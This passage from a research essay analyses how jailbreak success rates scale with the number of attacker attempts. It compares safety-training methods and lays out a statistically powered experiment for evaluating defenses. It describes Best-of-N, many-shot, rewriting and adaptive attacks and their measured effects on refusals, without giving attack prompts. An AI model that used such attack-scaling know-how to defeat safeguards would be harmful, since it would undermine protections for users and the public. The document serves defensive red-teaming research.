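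Uneven protection lowers the curve even if the average p stays the same. Suppose half the requests have a p of 2% and the attack can never break the other half. The average is 1%, the same as for a model where every request has a p of 1%, but after 1,000 attempts ASR is 50% instead of nearly 100%. For a given average p, equal protection is worst for the defender at every budget above one attempt. When the vulnerable requests are very easy to break, many of the attacker's successes are on requests that have already broken, so they don't raise ASR.

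Biroli reaches a similar conclusion for requests whose difficulty varies smoothly. In Biroli's model, for the same typical barrier, spreading difficulty more widely across requests gives more safety at large budgets than making every request equally hard, but less at small ones. A few requests become so hard that repeated sampling rarely succeeds, while others become easy.

For example, suppose p is log-normally distributed with a median of 1% on each of two models, and a request breaks once N exceeds 1/p. One standard deviation is a factor of ten on one model and about three on the other. After ten attempts, the attack has broken 16% of requests on the model with the wider spread and 2% on the other. After 100 attempts, it has broken 50% on both. After 1,000, it has broken 84% on the model with the wider spread and 98% on the other.

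Differences of this size occur in real models. In Biroli's fits, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B had similar median values of p, at about 6% and 5%, but p varied more for Llama, with one standard deviation being a factor of 6.6, compared with 2.0 for Gemma. These figures can't be used to rank the two models' defenses, because Biroli tuned the attack's strength separately for each. Both models also date from 2024.

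A developer needs to know which requests have become or remained easy before welcoming a wider spread. If attacks succeed on 16% of requests within ten attempts, that might be tolerable when those requests all ask for mild insults, but not when they include instructions for making a chemical weapon. For an attacker who wants one particular answer, the chance of success depends on that request's p, not on the average curve. If that p is 10%, an attacker who makes ten attempts has a 65% chance of getting the answer, even from the model with the almost perfectly flat curve.

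Training that lowers the exponent doesn't necessarily make the easy requests more vulnerable, but it may not protect them either. Suppose training leaves half the requests at a p of 10% and cuts the p of the other half from 0.01% to 0.0001%. ASR after 10,000 attempts falls from 82% to 50%, which is a real gain against a persistent attacker, but ASR after 100 attempts stays at about 50%. Comparing each request's p before and after training would reveal that the easy half hadn't improved, but comparing the two exponents would not.

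### The argument from work factor

The case for caring about exponents rests on the work factor, the computer security measure mentioned earlier. NIST, the US standards agency, defines *security strength* as a number associated with the operations needed to break a cryptographic system. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that real attackers have finite budgets and want a return on what they spend, so a developer doesn't need perfect robustness, only enough to make an attack cost more than its result is worth to the attacker.

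By that standard, the flat model does far better than the steep one. An attacker would need about 47,000 attempts to break 95% of requests on the steep model and 1.6 billion on the flat one, if both power laws held that far. The success rates at 10,000 attempts, 90% on the steep model and 70% on the flat one, don't show how large this difference is.

The analogy with cryptography supports this argument less than it seems to. If a key has k bits, an attacker who tries N different keys finds the right one with probability N/2^k. On logarithmic axes, that success rate has a slope of 1 for every key length. Adding a bit only lowers the line, which doubles the work needed for any given chance of success. Longer keys therefore improve the intercept, and that has been enough to protect most of the world's communications.

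Someone who thinks the exponent matters could reply that developers of language models have nothing like key length. Adding a bit to a key takes almost no extra work and reliably doubles the attacker's work, whereas in the classifier experiments by Howe and colleagues, doubling the compute for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker needed. When the intercept is this hard to raise, a smaller exponent would be valuable because it makes every increase in the intercept worth more.

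In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder listed work factor as a principle that applied only imperfectly to computers, as Smith (2012) recounts in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*. Attackers in the 1970s often got in by finding a flaw, without systematic trial and error, so counting the attempts needed to guess a password could miss the easiest way in. An attack curve has the same problem with a new jailbreak technique, because it measures only the technique that the testers used.

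One reply, also from Smith's history, is that researchers extended work factor to a wider range of attacks as they learned more about other kinds of vulnerability, and most analysts now accept the principle. But Smith adds that work factors for different kinds of attack often can't be compared directly. For example, guessing an encryption key and scanning a network for a vulnerable server are both trial-and-error searches, but they take very different kinds of effort.

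Ehghaghi and colleagues try to solve this by counting floating-point operations for every attack. Their results illustrate why a developer has to look at the attack that needs the least compute. Additional safety training on Qwen3-4B raised by 43% the compute that the rewriting attack needed to break half the HarmBench requests. The template attack needed less compute both before and after the training, and its requirement rose by only 16%, so an attacker free to choose between the two would have needed 16% more compute.

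Work factor can also overstate protection if attackers share jailbreaks, because the attack curve measures the effort of finding a jailbreak, and only the first attacker has to find it. Hughes and colleagues found that a prompt that had worked once worked again 46% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 15% of the time on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Someone who copied a prompt with a 46% success rate would need about two attempts on average, and about seven at 15%, however many the first attacker had made.

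### Forecasting beyond the tested budget

Exponents are also useful because developers can't test at every budget attackers might have. A team that could run only 100 attempts per request would prefer the steep model based on success rate alone. With reliable exponents, the team could predict that the ranking would reverse at 260 attempts.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) makes a similar argument about ordinary use, where the number of different queries grows instead of the number of attempts on each request. Its experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times the size of the evaluation. The paper argues that forecasts for billions of queries, too many to test in advance, would need only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But it considers only growth in the number of queries, and attackers also deliberately change the kind of queries they send.

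The predicted number of attempts an attacker needs is much more sensitive to the exponent than the predicted ASR is. If the flat model's exponent were 0.20 instead of 0.15, its predicted ASR at 10,000 attempts would rise from 70% to 76%, while the predicted number of attempts needed to break 95% of requests would fall from 1.6 billion to 25 million. A forecast of ASR can therefore be useful even when a forecast of the required attempts is almost worthless. If the exponent drifts upward, as it does in Biroli's data, both predictions would be too favorable to the defender.

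SABER has had some success at forecasting how many attempts an attack needs when the target is close to the tested budget. From 200 attempts per request, it predicted that three combinations of attack, model and judge would reach 95% success after 466, 382 and 197 attempts. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223. All errors were below 20%, but no target was more than two and a half times the tested budget. The prediction for the flat model extends to 16 million times the tested budget.

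### When the attack changes

The main objection to all of these uses is that an exponent applies only to one combination of attack, model, judge and test set. In SABER's tests, neither GPT-4.1 mini nor Llama 3.1 8B had a better exponent in general, because their order depended on the attack. Under random text changes, GPT-4.1 mini had the smaller exponent, at 0.37 against 0.81 with the HarmBench classifier as judge and 0.31 against 0.54 with GPT-4.1 mini as judge. Under Jailbreak-R1, the model trained to rewrite requests, Llama had the smaller exponent, at 0.64 against 0.99 with the HarmBench classifier and 0.51 against 0.72 with GPT-4.1 mini. The Beta model fitted the 0.64 case poorly, but the order is the same with the other judge.

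Attackers can also combine methods. Hughes and colleagues added many-shot examples to Best-of-N on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and cut the attempts needed 28-fold, although the examples alone had worked on just 6.3% of requests. For three other models, they combined Best-of-N with an opening passage that a second model had optimized.

The published success rates are enough to estimate whether the combinations changed the exponent. The table gives the slope of −log(ASR) for ordinary Best-of-N from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts. For the combined attack, it gives the slope from the point where that attack matched the ordinary attack's final success rate to 6,000 attempts.

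| Model | Saving in attempts | Exponent, ordinary attack | Exponent, combined attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28-fold | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| GPT-4o | 40-fold | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17-fold | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85-fold | 0.29 | 0.48 |

Each exponent for the combined attack is estimated from only two points, and the models are from 2024. Still, the estimates suggest that on Claude and GPT-4o, adding many-shot examples mainly reduced the number of attempts needed, with little change in the exponent. The exponent fell by half on Gemini 1.5 Pro and rose by about two-thirds on Gemini 1.5 Flash. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, doubling *a* would have multiplied the attempts needed by about 12, less than half the factor by which the many-shot examples reduced them.

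A new attack may change the shape of the curve, not just move or tilt the line. If it makes success grow exponentially, as the injections tested by Halder and colleagues did, the new curve has no equivalent of the old exponent. The attacker model may also improve. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* found that more capable models are better attackers, so a curve measured with this year's attacker model may not hold for next year's.

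Supporters of exponents can answer that this objection applies equally to the alternatives. A success rate at one budget also depends on the attack, the judge and the test set, and a 28-fold reduction in the attempts needed makes an intercept out of date at least as quickly as an exponent. A better attack can even make the exponent more important. If a combined attack needed 28 times fewer attempts against both the flat and the steep model without changing their exponents, the curves would cross after about nine attempts instead of 260, and the flat model would be safer at nearly every budget.

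That answer assumes that the new attack affects both models about equally. Suppose instead that someone finds a weakness in the flat model's training, and the new attack cuts the attempts needed by a factor of a thousand on that model but only by half on the steep one. The crossing moves out to about 2,900 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, the attack has broken 89% of requests on the flat model and 93% on the steep one, so the flat model's lead has shrunk from 20 percentage points to about three, even though neither exponent has changed.

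## Designing a fair comparison of the two strategies

Most published comparisons use models that differ in more than their safety training, or report attack success at only one compute budget. To find out which strategy scales, a developer has to train versions of one model that differ only in safety-training method, then attack them all the same way over a wide range of budgets.

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this kind of test to a clinical trial. Doctors would reject a trial that compared three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another, however many patients it had. The developer should likewise write down what the test will measure before training anything. In this case, it is the difference in α, the exponent from the Beta model, between two versions of one model, for a specified set of requests, attack, judge and range of attempts.

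### Training the versions

The developer trains four versions of the same base model:

| Version | Training |
|---|---|
| Control | Benign conversations only |
| Data-coverage | Harmful requests, plain and inside known attacks, with safe answers |
| Mechanism-targeting | Circuit breaking on harmful answers to the same requests |
| Combined | Both methods, within the same compute limit |

The control goes through the same number of training steps as the others, since any further training can change how often a model refuses.

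Applying both strategies to the same base model makes the comparison fairer, because pretraining affects which jailbreaks work. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 75 base models with 1 billion parameters each. They trained two copies of every base model, changing only the order of the examples. The two copies broke on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their rates of non-refusal. When the base models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. A developer who applied each strategy to a different base model would partly be measuring the difference between the base models. This effect may be larger or smaller in bigger models, so the main comparison is worth repeating on a second base model.

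Downloading a published version of each defense takes less work than retraining it but is less reliable. *AnchorRep* (2026) retrained four existing defenses from the same base models on the same data, partly because the public circuit-broken model had an oddly high score on a test of general ability. But the results of retraining depend on the settings used. For one of the defenses, the default settings in the released code ruined the model's answers to benign prompts, while the settings in the original paper did not. Each method should therefore get the same amount of tuning, on requests that don't appear in the final test.

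It is best to give both methods the same limit on training compute, including compute for tuning, and let each use whatever amount works best within it. Circuit breaking took 150 steps in its original form, and running it as long as a slower method could damage the model.

The versions also need the same benign refusal rate, because a model can resist attacks by refusing almost everything. *MixAT* (2025) compared several kinds of adversarial training on Zephyr 7B, a 2023 model. The model answered 94% of harmless questions that sound dangerous after training on paraphrased attacks, but only 50% after training on small changes to the numbers that represent the prompt's words. The second version also resisted handwritten jailbreaks and a gradient attack much better, but this may be partly because it refused more in general. To match the rates, the developer can train with each method at several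 strengths and choose the strength that gives, say, 5% refusals on a separate set of benign requests. The developer also needs to limit lost capability, since a model that answers everything badly would still pass the refusal check.

A fair comparison should also apply the attack's changes to benign requests. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) describes a test in which Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful requests written in code. The model may have recognized the harm, or it may have refused anything written in code, and only a test with benign requests in the same code could show which.

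The comparison includes a combined version because a developer can use both strategies. In the *MixAT* tests, at least one attack worked on 77.5% of requests after training on paraphrases and 67.5% after training on changes to the internal numbers. Alternating the two methods lowered the rate to 22.5%, and applying both to the same examples lowered it to 15%. Each rate comes from a single budget.

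Finally, each version needs several training runs with different random seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) trained models five times on the same data and settings. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds. With only one run per method, researchers could easily mistake a gap of that size for an effect of the method.

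### Varying the amount of data and the model size

To test whether more defender effort helps, the developer repeats the training with, for example, 500, 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 safety examples. Spacing the sizes by a constant multiple makes it easier to see whether each fourfold increase changes the intercept, the exponent or neither.

Researchers also have to repeat the same training at several model sizes. Three sizes are enough to check whether the ranking of the methods holds, but not to estimate a trend. Canale recommends at least five sizes from one family, spanning a factor of 100, and gives a formula for the precision of the fitted slope. If α scatters around its trend with a standard deviation of 0.05, five evenly spaced sizes give a 95% margin of ±0.10 for the change in α per tenfold increase in size. Three sizes give a margin of ±0.45, which is too wide to be useful.

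A larger model may also look safer because the attacker didn't grow with it. Canale's remedy is to test each model size with a fixed attacker and with one that grows in proportion to the target. If the two give different trends, the difference comes from the attacker.

Three methods, four amounts of data, five model sizes and five seeds would take 300 training runs. The developer can cut this to 120 by varying the amount of data only at the middle size and using the largest amount at the other four. Controls add 25 runs. The smaller design can't show whether larger models need more data, but it still tests all three meanings of "scales".

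### Three groups of attacks

The attacks should include some that appear in the data-coverage training, some that neither method has seen, and some adapted to each defense. Results on seen attacks alone would favor data coverage. On Zephyr, training on paraphrased attacks cut their success rate from 87.5% to 2.5%, but the success rate of the gradient attack, which wasn't in the training data, fell only from 85% to 55%.

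*The Attacker Moves Second* tested both circuit breaking and training on known attacks, so there is no reason to exempt either strategy from adaptive attacks. It is hard, however, to adapt the attacks equally well to both. Two teams of similar skill could each attack one strategy, with the same working hours, attacker model, and number of queries to the target. They would develop their attacks on requests kept out of the test, then freeze the attacks before testing. Running both teams' attacks on every version of the model also shows whether an attack exploits one defense or is stronger in general.

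The teams should also allow for differences between seeds. Chang and colleagues compared 91 attack templates. The best template for a model was still the best in only 67% of pairs when the post-training seed changed, and in 27% when the pretraining seed changed. An attack adapted to a single training run may therefore understate how vulnerable the method is.

A sensible attack for the main comparison is repeated sampling with random text changes that neither method has trained on, because its attempts are independent. The same analysis works for an adapted attack that improves a prompt step by step if each full restart counts as one attempt.

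### Decisions to fix before the test

With this many curves, a developer could nearly always find some attack, judge or range of budgets that favors the method it prefers. Nguyen and colleagues show how much such choices can change the results. An attack that translates requests into less common languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when the judge only checked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time when the judge was a language model following written criteria. In another test, a rewriting attack led a fictional-scenario attack by 32 percentage points, but trailed it by 50 points after the researchers changed the number of answers allowed and the number of separate searches.

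The developer should therefore publish these choices before seeing any results:

- the judge, the rules for auditing it, and a second judge as a check
- the budget range, such as 1 to 1,000 attempts, and what happens to requests that never break
- the fit window, meaning the part of the curve used to calculate the slope
- the main comparison and the smallest difference in α that matters

Because a pure delay can look like a smaller exponent, the developer should also compare local slopes over the same range of failure rates, such as from 50% to 20%. If one version never reaches 20% within the budget, the comparison has to use a range that both versions reached.

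Two trial runs can catch mistakes in the analysis. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares two samples from the same model, where the true difference is zero. Here, the developer can do the same by splitting the control's attempts into two halves and comparing the exponents. For the second run, the developer can create a known delay by replacing a random 90% of the stored answers with refusals, which divides every per-attempt success probability, p, by ten. A sound analysis should then find that an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts and that α has hardly changed.

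### How many requests the comparison needs

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) suggests calculating the smallest difference a test can detect before deciding whether to run it. An example in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* uses 159 requests, an α of 0.4 and a β of 4. Under the Beta model, this α and β give an ASR of 9% after one attempt, 74% after 100 and 89% after 1,000.

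The variance of the estimated α is v/K, where K is the number of requests. If the testers could make unlimited attempts and so learn every p exactly, v would be

v = [ψ′(β) − ψ′(α + β)] / {[ψ′(α) − ψ′(α + β)][ψ′(β) − ψ′(α + β)] − ψ′(α + β)²}

Here ψ′ is the trigamma function, the second derivative of log Γ. Its values at 0.4, 4 and 4.4 are 7.275, 0.284 and 0.255, which give v = 0.21 and a standard error of √(0.21/159) = 0.036. A limited number of attempts leaves each p uncertain, which adds terms to the formula and makes v larger.

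Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate. If the two versions' estimates have independent errors and the same standard error, the difference has to be at least (1.96 + 0.84) × √2, or 3.96, times that standard error.

| Attempts per request | Standard error of α, 159 requests | Smallest detectable difference | Requests needed to detect 0.1 | Total attempts per version |
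|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.088 | 0.35 | 1,950 | 19,500 |
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.19 | 580 | 58,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.16 | 400 | 400,000 |
| Unlimited | 0.036 | 0.14 | 330 | – |

A difference of 0.1 in the exponent is large enough to matter, because halving the failure rate takes 5.7 times as many attempts with an exponent of 0.4 and ten times as many with 0.3. But 159 requests are too few to detect that difference reliably, even with unlimited attempts. Hughes and colleagues used a set of this size, so the "bit" of change that one of them saw after circuit breaking could be real but too small to confirm with their data.

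Extra attempts soon stop helping because they only measure the same requests more precisely. In this example, about 19 of the 159 requests would have p below 0.1%, and about 8 would have p below 0.01%. The slope at large budgets depends on the ratio between those two small groups. Another set of 159 requests might easily contain 15 and 10, or 23 and 5, and no number of attempts on the first set would reveal this variation. Doubling the number of requests roughly doubles both groups.

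Finding enough requests is possible. Chang and colleagues gathered 1,240 plain harmful requests from public test sets after removing prompts that overlapped with their training data. Near-copies of one request don't count as separate, though, so they should stay together when the data is resampled.

Using the same requests for every version can reduce the number needed. If the errors in the two estimates of α have correlation ρ, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of one estimate. With a ρ of 0.5, the 580 requests in the table become 290. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that a common mistake in this calculation is to leave out the factor of 2, which gives half the number of requests required. The reduction may be small here, because circuit breaking seems to change which requests are hard. Planning for 580 is safer unless a pilot test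 shows a high correlation.

If random seeds alone change α with a standard deviation of 0.05, the chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 with 580 requests falls from 80% to about 55%, even with five seeds per version. Only more seeds can reduce that part of the error. Stronger models need more attempts per request. If every p were ten times smaller, the same precision would require roughly ten times as many.

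The formula also assumes that errors in α follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against relying on such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points, so the developer should check the plan by simulation. For each version, a program draws a p for each request from a Beta distribution, with the two versions' values of α set 0.1 apart. It then draws the successes and fits α to each version. The share of 1,000 repetitions in which the test detects a difference estimates the chance of finding one. The program can also simulate variation between seeds and the judge's errors.

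Showing that two exponents are the same takes more data than showing that they differ. If 0.1 is the smallest difference that matters, the whole 95% interval for the difference has to lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With 159 requests and 100 attempts each, the interval extends 0.13 on either side of the estimate, so no result could meet this standard. The developer would need nearly 800 requests to have an 80% chance of meeting it when the true difference is zero. A test on 159 requests that finds no significant change in the exponent therefore isn't evidence that the training only moved the intercept.

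### What to report

The developer should publish the whole curve for every training run, with its local slopes and the number of successes on each request. The per-request counts matter because uneven protection can produce a small exponent while leaving the easiest requests as easy as before. They also let other researchers fit a different model if the Beta distribution fits poorly.

If two curves cross, or seem likely to, the report should give the crossing budget with an interval, which can be extremely wide. For the flat and steep models described earlier, the exponents differed by 0.10 and the curves crossed at about 1,800 attempts. With 580 requests, the 95% interval for that difference would run from 0.03 to 0.17, so the crossing could lie anywhere from about 540 to 1.5 million attempts, even if the success rates at 100 attempts were known exactly. If the interval for the difference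 includes zero, the curves may never cross.

The table lists the main results that a method could have relative to the other method, and what the developer could conclude from each.

| Result | Conclusion it permits |
|---|---|
| Higher intercept, with the whole interval for the difference in α between −0.1 and 0.1 | The attacker needs more attempts, by a factor that the test has measured. There is no meaningful advantage in the exponent. |
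| Smaller exponent on seen attacks only | The training works against those attacks. It may not help against new ones. |
| Smaller exponent on held-out attacks but not on adapted ones | The protection extends to new attacks, but an attacker who knows the defense can remove the advantage in the exponent. |
| Smaller exponent on held-out and adapted attacks | The method scales better with the attacker's budget, within the tested range and for these kinds of attack. |
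| The same advantage at every model size | The advantage doesn't depend on one model size. Predictions for much larger models remain uncertain. |
| Exponent keeps falling as safety data increases | More effort by the defender also makes the curve flatter, up to the largest amount tested. |
| A plateau in the success rate | Some requests withstood this attack up to the tested budget. A lasting ceiling is plausible only if restarts and other attacks level off too. |
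| Interval for the difference in α includes both zero and values beyond ±0.1 | The test can't tell whether the exponents differ. It needs more requests or more seeds. |
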